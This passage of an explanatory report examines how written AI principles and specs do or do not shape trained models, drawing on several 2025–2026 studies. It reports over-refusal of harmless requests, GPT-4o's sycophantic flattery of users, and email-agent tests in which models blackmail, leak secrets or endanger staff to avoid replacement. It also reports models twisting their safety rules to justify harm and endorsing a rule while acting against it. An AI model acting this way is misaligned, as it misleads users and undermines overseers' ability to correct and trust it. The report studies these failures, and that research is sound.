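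Disagreement between models can also have causes outside the spec. Claude Opus 4 blocked a harmless request for a study plan in synthetic biology. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a filter for biological risks that Anthropic had deployed with the model, so reading Claude's constitution would not have revealed the cause. Some larger models refused to write code that used "unsafe" types in Rust, a programming language in which "unsafe" is an ordinary technical term, while smaller models answered normally. The researchers suspect that additional safety training made the larger models too cautious, which would be a generalization error.

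The judges often disagreed about whether answers followed the Model Spec. Of 5,000 answers, Claude Sonnet 4 marked 48.1% as violations, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers. A version of kappa for more than two judges gave an overall score of 0.42.

In one example, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. The o3 judge passed the response because everything in it was true. The Claude judge failed it because leaving out two established theories made it less accurate. Both readings are defensible, and adding a sentence about deliberate omissions to the Model Spec could settle the matter. If graders split like this during training, the model would receive conflicting rewards for the same behavior, even though nobody had made a careless mistake.

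### Measuring and repairing ambiguous rules

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) borrows two of the legal system's remedies for ambiguous rules. Legislatures and agencies can rewrite an unclear rule, and judges can follow shared conventions for interpreting it.

The researchers rephrased 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution as rules, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." Five open AI models then judged whether answers from real chatbot conversations followed each rule. On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the 1,000 conversations tested. For a rule about showing a desire only for humanity's benefit, the judges disagreed in more than 85% of conversations.

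To measure how divided the judges were, He and colleagues used entropy:

D = −(p × log₂ p + q × log₂ q)

Here p is the share of judges who say the answer complies, and q is the share who say it doesn't. The entropy is 0 when the judges are unanimous and 1 when they split evenly. With five judges, a 4–1 split gives 0.72 and a 3–2 split gives 0.97.

In one experiment, the researchers left the rules unchanged and told all five judges how to read them. They wrote twelve instructions based on legal conventions, including one to read the rule narrowly, by its literal wording, and one to read it broadly, by its purpose. They tested these on 5,000 conversations with the five rules that had divided the judges most. Entropy was highest or nearly the highest on every rule when the judges received no instructions. Without instructions, all five judges tended to read the rules broadly, but how strongly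 depended on the model and the rule. Switching to a new grader may therefore change the labels even if the rules stay the same.

In another experiment, He and colleagues rewrote the rules. They gave one judge model each of the twelve reading instructions in turn and treated it as twelve judges. A smaller model proposed ten new versions of a rule at a time, and the researchers kept the version that produced the least disagreement among the judges. They also trained a model to write revisions, rewarding it for agreement among the judges and for staying close to the original wording. Seven people checked whether the new versions still meant the same thing as the originals. The table shows the best revisions that most of the seven accepted, tested on the same 5,000 conversations. For scale, the entropy is 0.41 when one of the twelve judges disagrees with the rest.

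| Original requirement | Revised requirement | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
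| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These are large improvements for such small edits, and they are good evidence that a developer can find and repair ambiguous wording. Some of the gain may come from conversations unrelated to the rule being edited. Most conversations have nothing to do with torture, for example, and under the original torture rule a strict judge could fail a bread recipe because it doesn't oppose torture. Nearly any judge would pass the recipe under the revised rule.

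But the revised rule also requires less. A neutral description of torture would satisfy it, even if the developer wanted the assistant to express opposition. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgments may not match what a rule's writers intended. Courts can consult records of why a legislature passed a law, but the early AI constitutions had no such records. Anthropic partly filled this gap by explaining its reasons in the 2026 constitution. The researchers also didn't train a model on the revised rules, so the experiment measures only how graders read them.

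### How GPT-4o came to flatter its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said the update had also validated people's doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company withdrew it within days and published two accounts of what had happened.

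The text did not allow this behavior. Two weeks before the update, OpenAI had published an edition of the Model Spec with a rule called "Don't be sycophantic", under which the assistant should give constructive feedback and not change its position just to agree with the user. The edition also rules out white lies. For example, the assistant should not promise a user who cheated on a girlfriend that she will forgive them.

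It is less clear how well a grader could have applied the rule. In one of its examples, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku that doesn't have the traditional number of syllables. Both the acceptable and unacceptable answers praise the poem warmly, but the acceptable one also suggests an improvement and points out the syllable count. A grader that relied mainly on tone could have failed to distinguish them, but OpenAI reported no test of this.

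The likely cause of GPT‑4o's sycophancy was in its training. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach models how to apply the Model Spec, and that it had focused too much on this short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update introduced a new reward based on these ratings, as well as changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

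Giving user ratings more weight can make a flattering answer outscore an honest one, even if the rule and all the ratings stay the same. In a hypothetical example, the main reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.2 and 0.9. The honest answer scores higher (0.76 to 0.69) when user ratings make up 30% of the total, but the flattering answer scores higher (0.75 to 0.60) when they make up 50%. The order reverses at about 36%.

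The error was in how much user ratings counted, which no one could discover by reading the Model Spec or any single rating. It therefore doesn't fit neatly into a debate about principles and labels. Someone who enjoys a flattering answer and clicks thumbs-up has recorded a real preference, and had no labeling instructions to misapply. The error is closest to the second of OpenAI's four reasons for a mismatch, in which training accidentally teaches something that the text forbids. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account describes a training run without the new reward, so it remains uncertain how much user ratings contributed.

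### Why the tests missed it

The new model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. It also did well when the company gave it to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old model. This comparison relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback OpenAI had used in the reward, so it was likely to favor a sycophantic model.

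Some expert testers had noticed that the model felt slightly off. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Employees set up a chat channel to discuss the problem. But users preferred this version and were more likely to return to it each day, so OpenAI released it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

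People found the fault by talking to the model, much as someone had to read the CPR answers to see that the rule was bad. In its longer account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavior problems block a launch. It also acknowledged that "stating our goals isn't enough on its own".

### A suspicious sentence in the system prompt

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. Late on Sunday it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

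The prompt edit led many people to conclude, wrongly, that one badly chosen sentence had caused the behavior. Willison (2025) published a comparison of leaked versions of the prompt. In the old version, OpenAI told the model to "try to match the user's vibe". In the new one, it told the model to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee had also written that the original system message had unintended effects and that the company had found an antidote.

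OpenAI later confirmed that the sentence was not the cause, as Willison noted in an update. Other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. A faulty system prompt can cause bad behavior, as Grok's did in July 2025, but in this case readers blamed a plausible sentence for the effects of a change in training. Running the old and new models with the same prompt would have been a simple check. OpenAI could do this easily, but most ChatGPT users couldn't because they had access to only one version at a time and didn't control the system prompt.

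The incident supports the third position most clearly, because a good written rule was already public and the model still moved in the opposite direction. The prompt edit reduced the harm within hours, which also shows the value of text that the model reads while answering, but OpenAI treated that edit as temporary. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2025) that an instruction not to flatter might only teach a model to avoid flattery when it would be obvious, which would make the fault harder to find.

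Correcting individual ratings would probably have been a poor remedy, because so many of them were sincere. OpenAI could instead give them less weight in the reward or remove them from it. Restoring the old model was faster than either and didn't require OpenAI to know the exact cause. But it could undo only what the update had introduced. According to The Decoder, the restored March version had problems with sycophancy too.

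### What access to the training reveals

OpenAI's staff could inspect the reward signals, the separate tests of each change, the user statistics and the testers' comments. Outsiders had the Model Spec, their own conversations and the leaked prompts. With these, they could recognize the flattery within about two days and establish that it broke a published rule. They could not learn that user ratings had become part of the reward until OpenAI told them.

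In 2026, OpenAI used the same kind of access to trace its models' stranger habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. According to Gizmodo, the references were especially common among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. The personality's system prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", but that instruction did not mention goblins. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers that did not. It found that one reward signal gave higher scores to answers that mentioned the creatures than to otherwise similar ones.

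This is the third question of the diagnosis in practice, and a single unusual word made it much easier to answer than it would be for flattery. OpenAI found the pattern in its training data as well as in the reward. *Where the goblins came from* reports that the answers used to train GPT-5.5 included many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, which OpenAI had retired in March, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data.

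## Does an edited principle reach the trained model?

Suppose the assistant needlessly refers tired people to a doctor because of the principle "Recommend a doctor when the user mentions a health problem." A developer changes the ending to "when the user describes signs of illness." How soon the needless referrals stop depends on how the developer uses the principle.

| Use of the text | What the developer must do after the edit |
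|---|---|
| A model reads it every time it runs | Nothing more |
| A grader applies it to make training data | Have the grader judge the answers again, then retrain the reward model and the assistant |
| The assistant trains on documents about it | Produce new documents, then retrain the assistant on them and usually on example answers too |

### Policies that a model reads as it works

Some safety classifiers, separate models that check what users and assistants write, now read their rules each time they run, as an assistant reads its system prompt. Older classifiers learn from thousands of examples that people have labeled safe or unsafe under a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier is not given the policy and has to infer it from the labels, so changing the policy means retraining the classifier.

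The two gpt-oss-safeguard models are classifiers that anyone can download. They take a policy and a piece of content, reason in writing, and decide whether the content breaks the policy. A developer could write a policy against needless referrals, and any edit to it would apply to the next answer the classifier checked. But the assistant would keep writing the referrals, so the developer would have to block the flagged answers or have the assistant try again.

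OpenAI first developed this approach for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts. The tool reviews the output of products such as the video generator Sora 2. When OpenAI launches a model, it often starts with a strict policy and adjusts it after seeing which risks arise in practice. Adjusting the policy is faster than retraining a classifier. For this tool, the claim that a developer can fix a mistake by editing the text is almost literally true.

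This speed requires more computation, because the tool reasons about everything it checks. In some recent launches, this reasoning took up as much as 16% of total computation. To save money in areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner will read. Editing the policy cannot affect harmful content that those classifiers miss, so part of the system still depends on labels.

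A model can also read the right policy and misapply it. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a test in which each model received several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if the model judged the content correctly under every policy.

| Model | Correct under every policy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
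| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, without the extra training | 32.1% |

These figures understate how often the model applies a single policy correctly. If errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would get all five right only 47% of the time. Even so, a developer who edits one of several policies cannot assume that the classifier will apply all of them correctly. The extra training in applying policies raised the scores by 11 to 14 percentage points, so the ability to follow a new policy comes partly from expert judgments.

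OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, though it gives no figures for the comparison. It suggests training such a classifier for more complex risks. The finding suggests using a written policy for rules that change often or have few examples, and labels for stable rules where a small gain in accuracy is worth the cost of labeling.

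Later work has extended the approach. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* introduced ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, comes with a smaller classifier that also receives the rules each time it runs. After an update added rules, the classifier did about equally well on old and new ones. On the simplest set of user requests, its F1 score, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.97 for both. On AI responses, it caught only about half of the violations of either the old or the new rules.

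That result shows that new rules don't have to displace old ones. It is weaker evidence of how the classifier would handle a rule it has never seen, because the new rules had also appeared in a second stage of its training.

OpenAI's main reasoning models learn its safety policies during training. An edited policy can therefore reach Safety Reasoner immediately, but it reaches the main models only after a later training run. Until then, Safety Reasoner may block answers that the main models learned to give under the old wording.

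### How pooling dilutes an edit

When a grader applies a written principle during training, the rest of the dataset dilutes the effect of editing it. In the system Bai and colleagues built, each of the sixteen principles produced about 11,400 of the roughly 318,000 AI and human labels, or 3.6%.

Most labels made using the edited principle would stay the same. If 1% of the prompts concerned minor health complaints, about 114 of those prompts would have been labeled using the edited principle, and the reward model would have to learn the correction from those labels.

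The reward model also receives only the conversation and the answers, not the principle that produced each label. It therefore cannot learn that one principle favors a referral while another has no bearing on it, and instead learns roughly the average label across principles.

For example, take two answers to the user who slept badly, one of which recommends a doctor. Under the faulty principle, the grader gives that answer a 90% chance of being better, and after the edit 10%. If the other fifteen principles have no bearing on the choice, each gives it 50%. The average label is then:

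before the edit: (0.9 + 15 × 0.5) / 16 = 52.5%

after the edit: (0.1 + 15 × 0.5) / 16 = 47.5%

Under the formula for preference labels, these averages give the referral a lead of 0.10 before the edit and a deficit of 0.10 after it. The table shows results for other circumstances. A positive number means the reward model favors the referral.

| Situation | Score difference before | Score difference after |
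|---|---|---|
| The other fifteen principles have no bearing | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Three other principles also favor the referral by 90% to 10% | +0.41 | +0.20 |
| The developer adds new labels but keeps the old ones | +0.10 | 0 |
| The developer adds the correction to all sixteen principles | +0.10 | −2.20 |

Overlapping principles are the most serious obstacle. A general instruction to prefer cautious or responsible answers can favor a referral without mentioning doctors, so the developer may not think to edit it. In the second row, reversing the reward takes three edits. Keeping old data is another obstacle, because the old and new labels cancel out. The developer has to replace or outnumber the old labels to correct the reward.

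A small score difference can still matter, because reinforcement learning can amplify it. If β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting version, the best balance between score and penalty is:

new odds = starting odds × e^(score difference / β)

Suppose the assistant starts out recommending a doctor half the time. With β = 0.1 and fifteen neutral principles, training would raise that rate to 73% under the old wording and lower it to 27% under the new. With β = 1, the same edit would move the rate only from 52.5% to 47.5%. If three other principles also favor the referral, the edit would lower the rate only from 98% to 88%, even with β = 0.1. Real training may stop well short of this balance, but the calculation shows that editing one principle in sixteen can have a large effect if the others are neutral and a much smaller one if some of them also favor the referral.

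Two other features of the 2022 method would weaken the edit. In the neutral case, limiting the grader's probabilities to between 40% and 60% reduces the score difference from 0.10 to about 0.025 in either direction. The first training stage has its own sixteen principles. A fault in one of them could affect about 23% of the rewritten answers, since each went through four rounds and 1 − (15/16)⁴ is 0.228. Correcting the grader's principle would not change any of those answers.

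Drawing principles at random is only one way to use a constitution. OpenAI's rule-based rewards apply every relevant rule to an answer, though they depend on an accurate grader. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic divided Claude's constitution into smaller sections and matched them to individual examples. Claude wrote requests for advice about difficult ethical situations, drafted an answer to each, reviewed the draft against the relevant section, and rewrote it to fit that section as closely as possible.

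Models trained on the finished answers misbehaved in about 1% of tests that tempted them to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Without the final rewriting step, the rate was 19%. If a developer corrected a section, every answer rewritten under it could carry the correction, with no other principles drawn at random to dilute it. But the experiment did not compare two wordings of the same section.

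### Training on documents about the text

In a newer method, the assistant learns about its spec from ordinary prose. Before post-training, the developer adds a stage called midtraining, in which the model trains on many AI-written documents, such as articles, memos or reports, about a chosen subject. The model then trains on example conversations as usual.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) argues that example answers alone often leave the intended lesson unclear. Its simplest experiment used stated cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. A model could learn from these to prefer affordable things, American things, or just certain cheeses.

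The researchers wrote two specs that explained the same tastes differently, one by affordability and the other by attachment to America. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, on documents about each spec, then trained both copies on the same cheese conversations. The copy trained on the affordability spec later preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion. The copy trained on the America spec expressed more pro-American views on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained only on the documents showed the values less strongly.

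This is direct evidence that changing a text can change what a model learns, even when the example answers stay the same. In the tired user's case, it suggests that an explanation such as "a referral is for signs of illness, and a needless one wastes the user's time" might help a model generalize correctly from examples that all happen to involve serious symptoms. That would address a generalization error that relabeling or rereading the examples would not reveal.

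Li and colleagues next tested a more serious behavior by putting models in the role of a company's email agent that discovers it may be replaced and can prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. Their spec explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being shut down. The example conversations were short exchanges with a user and didn't involve any such situation.

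| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of the researchers' training | 68% | 54% |
| Example answers with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then example answers | 5% | 7% |

The documents also reduced the need for examples. With 41 million tokens of documents, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many example conversations for a similar result. Qwen3 needed about a tenth as many when the examples included reasoning. With 80,000 examples, the largest set tested, Qwen3 did almost as well without the documents, and both versions had rates near zero. A developer with plenty of good examples may therefore gain less from documents, although the test was too easy at that point to show a difference.

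The timing of this stage might affect how a model interprets the text. In comments on *Model spec midtraining*, one of the researchers said that the documents normally come before the model learns to act as an assistant. The email-agent tests instead used models that were already assistants, to see whether the method would help with finished products. A commenter worried that a model aware of its own situation might read such documents as describing how its trainers want it to appear, and play along. The low rates of harmful action do not rule this out. If the commenter is right, a late correction could change how the model appears more than what it aims for.

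### Bare rules, reasons and subrules

Li and colleagues also used the method to compare three ways of writing a spec. Each version contained the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second added the reasons for each rule, and the third divided each rule into many subrules. The second and third versions were equally long, and the researchers used the same amount of training data for all three.

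Both longer specs led to fewer harmful actions than the bare rules. The researchers also checked the models' written reasoning for "policy misuse", in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify doing harm.

| Version of the spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Five bare rules | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

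This gives some support to Anthropic's decision to explain the reasoning in its constitution. It also suggests that if an assistant stretches a health rule to cover one bad night's sleep, explaining what the rule is for might work better than adding a list of exceptions. The advantage of reasons over subrules is clear only for Qwen2.5, because Qwen3 rarely twisted its rules after either was added.

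Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing an edit to a spec. But the researchers added substantial text to every rule, so it shows the effect of rewriting a whole small document. Adding an explanation to just one rule could have a much smaller effect.

### Whether later training erases the effect

Anthropic has used similar methods on its own models. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on a large set of both reduced the rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 65% to 19%, although the constitution doesn't directly discuss such scenarios. The researchers attribute the original failures mainly to Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, whereas the scenario had the model acting as an agent with tools.

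They also tested whether the models had merely memorized the text. Models that recalled more of the constitution also did better on open-ended questions about values and blackmailed less often, which suggests that they had done more than memorize it. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. A model that had not fully adopted an edited rule could therefore still give the new rule when a developer asked, "What would Claude do?"

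In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues gave several versions of a smaller Claude model the same reinforcement learning. The versions that had trained on constitutional documents kept their advantage throughout. The reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior, which the documents also encouraged.

OpenAI got a different result when later training had other aims. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, compares three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose well, another on 230,000 documents about systems that choose badly, and the third on neither set. All three then received reasoning training on mathematics, coding and question answering, but no safety training.

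On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the three copies ranked in the expected order. On more realistic chat tests, including one of compliance with the Model Spec, the copy that had read about good systems and the copy that had read about bad ones mostly scored alike, and both did at least as well as the copy that had read about neither. On tests in which the copies acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

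The documents came from another group's dataset of fictional scenarios and did not explain the Model Spec, so the experiment did not test whether documents can teach OpenAI's rules. If documents about misbehavior can improve behavior, part of the benefit may come from making the subject prominent, whatever the documents say about it. Correcting a rule by changing what one sentence recommends might then have little effect. The cheese experiment suggests that the content does matter, since two explanations of the same tastes led to different values.

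*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reviews another study, whose results fall between Anthropic's and OpenAI's. The researchers in that study trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about 40 values from Anthropic's constitution. They tested it after this stage, again after chat training, and again after training on unrelated mathematics problems. At every stage, it blackmailed about 18 percentage points less often than a model that wasn't trained on the documents.

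At first, the same model was also better at holding its position under two rounds of pressure and at handling conflicts between values, but these advantages disappeared after chat training. Putting the documents in a particular order or adding explicit reasoning to them made little lasting difference, so including the constitution mattered more than how the researchers arranged it. They did not test different wordings of the same value. A tired user who keeps asking "Shouldn't I see a doctor?" after getting the advice about coffee would be a harder test of the correction than one who accepts the advice.

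Unrelated training can also weaken the effect. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that the advantage from their documents disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. They suggest that developers may need to deliberately preserve values taught this way. In Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about its intended traits and then on conversations that displayed those traits. They found the conversations effective at instilling the traits robustly, including in unfamiliar situations. A developer who edits a principle would be wise to update the conversations as well as the documents.

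### When old examples contradict the new text

Baines and colleagues tested what happens when documents and examples conflict. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter that shares out the work fairly or by choosing the cheapest crew. Because the world is fictional, the models could not already know its rules.

The main experiment used GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters. The researchers trained one copy on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then trained it on 8,192 example assignments in which the fairest crew was also the cheapest, so the examples fit a motive of either fairness or low cost. In later test cases where the fairest crew was not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

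They then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases in which the dispatcher chose the cheapest crew instead of the one the charter prescribed. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time after this change. In the reverse experiment, a model trained on text about cost-cutting dispatchers chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, and making 2% of the examples contrary reduced this to 46%.

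A few leftover examples could undo an edited principle in the same way. If the new documents reserve doctor referrals for signs of illness but a few old conversations still send tired users to the doctor, the model may follow the conversations. The experiment probably exaggerates this danger, because the other 98% of examples fit both motives and only the 164 replacements distinguished between them. A real dataset would usually contain many examples that support the new rule.

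The repeated email-agent experiment is closer to that situation, because the remaining examples did support the spec. For each level of contamination, the researchers replaced some of the good answers with answers that contradicted the spec. These are the results for Qwen2.5.

| Examples that contradict the spec | Harmful actions, documents and examples | Harmful actions, examples only |
|---|---|---|
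| 0% | 6% | 44% |
| 2% | 31% | 65% |
| 20% | 67% | not given |

The documents still helped, but when 2% of the examples contradicted the spec, the rate of harmful actions rose fivefold. At 20%, the rate was as high as before any of this training. Qwen3 was much less sensitive, and its rate returned to the original level only when 80% of the examples contradicted the spec. Developers therefore have good reason to search the old examples for contradictions after editing a principle, although the effect of any they miss varies by model.

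Talking to the dispatcher models would not have exposed the problem. The model that had switched to the cheapest crews could still explain the charter and endorsed it about as often as the model that followed it. Some models that reason before answering quoted the charter in their reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. To find out whether an edit has reached a model, a developer has to test the model on cases where the old and new rules lead to different answers.

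The effect of the charter documents also depended on the type of later training. When a different model learned a task by imitating examples, the documents gave it an advantage of 34 percentage points over a control model in following the charter. The advantage was only 8 points when it learned the same task through reinforcement learning without written reasoning. The researchers ran most conditions only once, so these figures are less certain than the large effects in the main experiment.

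### Rules that appear only in the documents

A new sentence in a spec often has no matching example conversations yet. Baines and colleagues created this situation with a charter in which seven clauses could decide a case. They covered all seven in the documents but demonstrated only five in the example assignments.

Models learned the five demonstrated clauses fully, even without the documents. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter in 53% of cases, compared with 19% for a control model not trained on any text about it. For Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, the figures were 37% and 26%. Some of the documents worked through particular cases under those two clauses, and the gains shrank further when the researchers replaced those documents with general descriptions.

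The other test used an invented programming language, Python 4, in which every line ends with two semicolons and a statement can be true, false or "Perhaps". The documents described the language's rules, but the example programs demonstrated only half of the tested rules. As the models trained on the examples, they used the demonstrated rules more and the other rules less. In a separate run with reinforcement learning, use of the other rules rose but leveled off at around 20%, compared with more than 70% for the demonstrated ones.

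A clause that appears only in the documents can thus influence a model without reliably controlling it. A developer who corrects a principle will probably gain more from adding a few worked examples than from adding many more descriptions. Writing the examples takes some of the work that editing the text was supposed to avoid, although an AI model can write them from the corrected principle.

Baines and colleagues also repeated the cheese experiment on six models. They wanted to know whether the documents changed what a model learned from the examples, or just made it more pro-American or more interested in low prices regardless. For a trait T, they calculated:

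interaction = T(documents and examples) − T(examples only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

If documents alone raise a trait by 10 points, examples alone raise it by 5, and both together raise it by 15, the interaction is zero. A positive interaction means that the two together did more than the sum of their separate effects. Of twelve results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five could have been chance. The Llama model showed the strongest interaction for pro-American values and none for affordability. The researchers had to reconstruct parts of the original method and used one training run per condition, where Li and colleagues had used four. Their results still suggest that the neat separation in the cheese experiment depends heavily on the model and the value.

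### One sentence among thousands of documents

These experiments all test large changes, such as having a spec or not, or explaining every rule or none. None compares two models whose specs differ by a single sentence. The large effects show that a text can shape a model through this kind of training, so a smaller edit would plausibly have some effect. The experiments don't show how big that effect would be, or how many documents and examples the developer would have to change to get it.

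In the dispatcher experiment, each main set of documents had about 47,000 entries, written by AI models that were given the full rules each time. If the developer changed one clause of the charter, any document that explained the charter could still contain the old version. The developer would have to find and rewrite those passages or generate the whole set again, and then repeat every later stage of training.

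As with rubrics, the mistake spreads through the training data, but the corrected text can be used to generate a new set. Adding documents that merely deny the old rule would be quicker but risky. Baines and colleagues cite earlier work in which models learned imperfectly from documents that contained negations, so training on "Claude no longer recommends a doctor for one bad night" might strengthen the association between Claude and that recommendation.

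A developer in a hurry could skip the documents and train the current model directly on examples of the new rule, which can change its behavior. In an experiment in Usama and Qadir's *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026), an update that taught a model a new policy changed 23.7% of its multiple-choice decisions in the area the policy covered, but most of the decisions that changed were outside that area.

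A one-line edit would be convenient to test in the dispatcher's world. Under the charter, a crew qualifies for a voyage only if it has completed fewer than three that week. Researchers could change "three" to "two" and train four models, one for each combination of the old or new number in the documents and in the examples. A program could then generate cases in which the two versions select different crews. The results for clauses without examples suggest that changing the documents alone would work only some of the time.

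## Does a correction change only what it was meant to change?

Suppose the assistant follows the new rule, "Recommend a doctor when the user describes signs of illness", and stops giving tired users needless referrals. A user who has been exhausted for two months, but doesn't think of that as illness, may now get advice about coffee instead of a referral. A rule that applies to every conversation can cause mistakes in any of them. Correcting labels carries a similar risk, because training a model to fit a few corrected labels also changes its answers to other prompts.

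Researchers have mostly studied the side effects of text by putting it in prompts rather than training on it. These experiments take little compute and are easy to repeat, but they give only indirect evidence about training a model on the same text. The best evidence on training data is also somewhat indirect, because it comes from experiments with example answers rather than preference labels.

### The same text in ten models

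In *MedConstBench*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) put three constitutions about medical ethics into the system prompts of ten open models. One came from the American Medical Association (AMA), one came from World Health Organization (WHO) guidance on AI for health, and the third was a simple safety prompt based on "first, do no harm". The models also answered without a constitution for comparison.

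The models responded to 400 clinical dilemmas. The other nine models scored each answer from 0 to 2 on twelve criteria, three for each of four principles of medical ethics. The table gives the average change in score relative to having no constitution, calculated from the published scores.

| Constitution | Respecting patients' choices | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Justice | Worst change in one model's overall score |
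|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMA | +0.09 | +0.02 | +0.04 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| WHO | +0.09 | 0.00 | −0.02 | +0.17 | −0.32 |
| "First, do no harm" | −0.06 | +0.02 | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.12 |

The safety prompt slightly raised the score for avoiding harm, as intended, but it lowered the score for respecting patients' choices by more. A developer who tested only for harm would have missed that drop. But differences of 0.02 may be noise, and all the effects were weaker on a second set of 400 questions about medical ethics.

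The WHO text was the best choice for eight of the ten models on the dilemmas. It raised all four scores for a small model called MiMo-7B but lowered all four for Llama-3-8B, a model of similar size, whose overall score fell from 1.57 to 1.25. Since Llama-3-8B did worse on every principle, it seems more likely that it couldn't handle the prompt than that it traded some values for others. This difference between the models could not have been predicted by reading the WHO text.

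The AMA constitution raised the average scores on all four principles, but every constitution lowered at least one score in at least one of the ten models. Yang and colleagues' conclusion that no constitution improves all the principles at once therefore holds across all ten models, but is too strong for the averages.

### Editing one rule at a time

Replacing a whole constitution is a large change. Thareja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *MAC*, tested much smaller ones. Their system writes and edits a list of rules for finding private information in legal, medical and financial documents. One of its rules for court documents is to mark exact dates, such as "22 August 2003", but not vague ones, such as "on a day in June". The rules go into a model's prompt, and the model's parameters never change. The system repeats these steps:

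1. A model marks the private phrases in eight documents by following the current rules, and a program compares its marks with the correct ones.
2. A second model looks at the errors and decides whether to add, edit or remove a rule.
3. If the decision is to add or edit, another model writes the new wording.
4. The first model marks the same eight documents under the changed rules. The change stays only if the score rises. Otherwise the system tries again a few times and then keeps the old rules.
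5. At intervals, the system scores the whole list on 16 other documents. At the end it returns the version that scored best on them.

The model that edits rules receives the rule, examples of the errors with the surrounding text, and a written diagnosis of what went wrong. It also receives a log of earlier edits that failed to raise the score, so that it won't repeat them. The log's inclusion suggests that the other information isn't enough to predict the effect of a new wording, that sensible edits fail often enough to be worth recording, and that the reliable way to learn what an edit does is to try it. For a principle used in training, testing an edit means another training run.

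The method worked well with the largest model tested, which had 14 billion parameters. On legal documents it reached an F1 score of 67.3, compared with 50.1 for the better of two methods that don't organize the prompt into rules. With a 3-billion-parameter model on medical documents, it scored lower than both of those methods. These scores are rough because each came from only 16 test documents.

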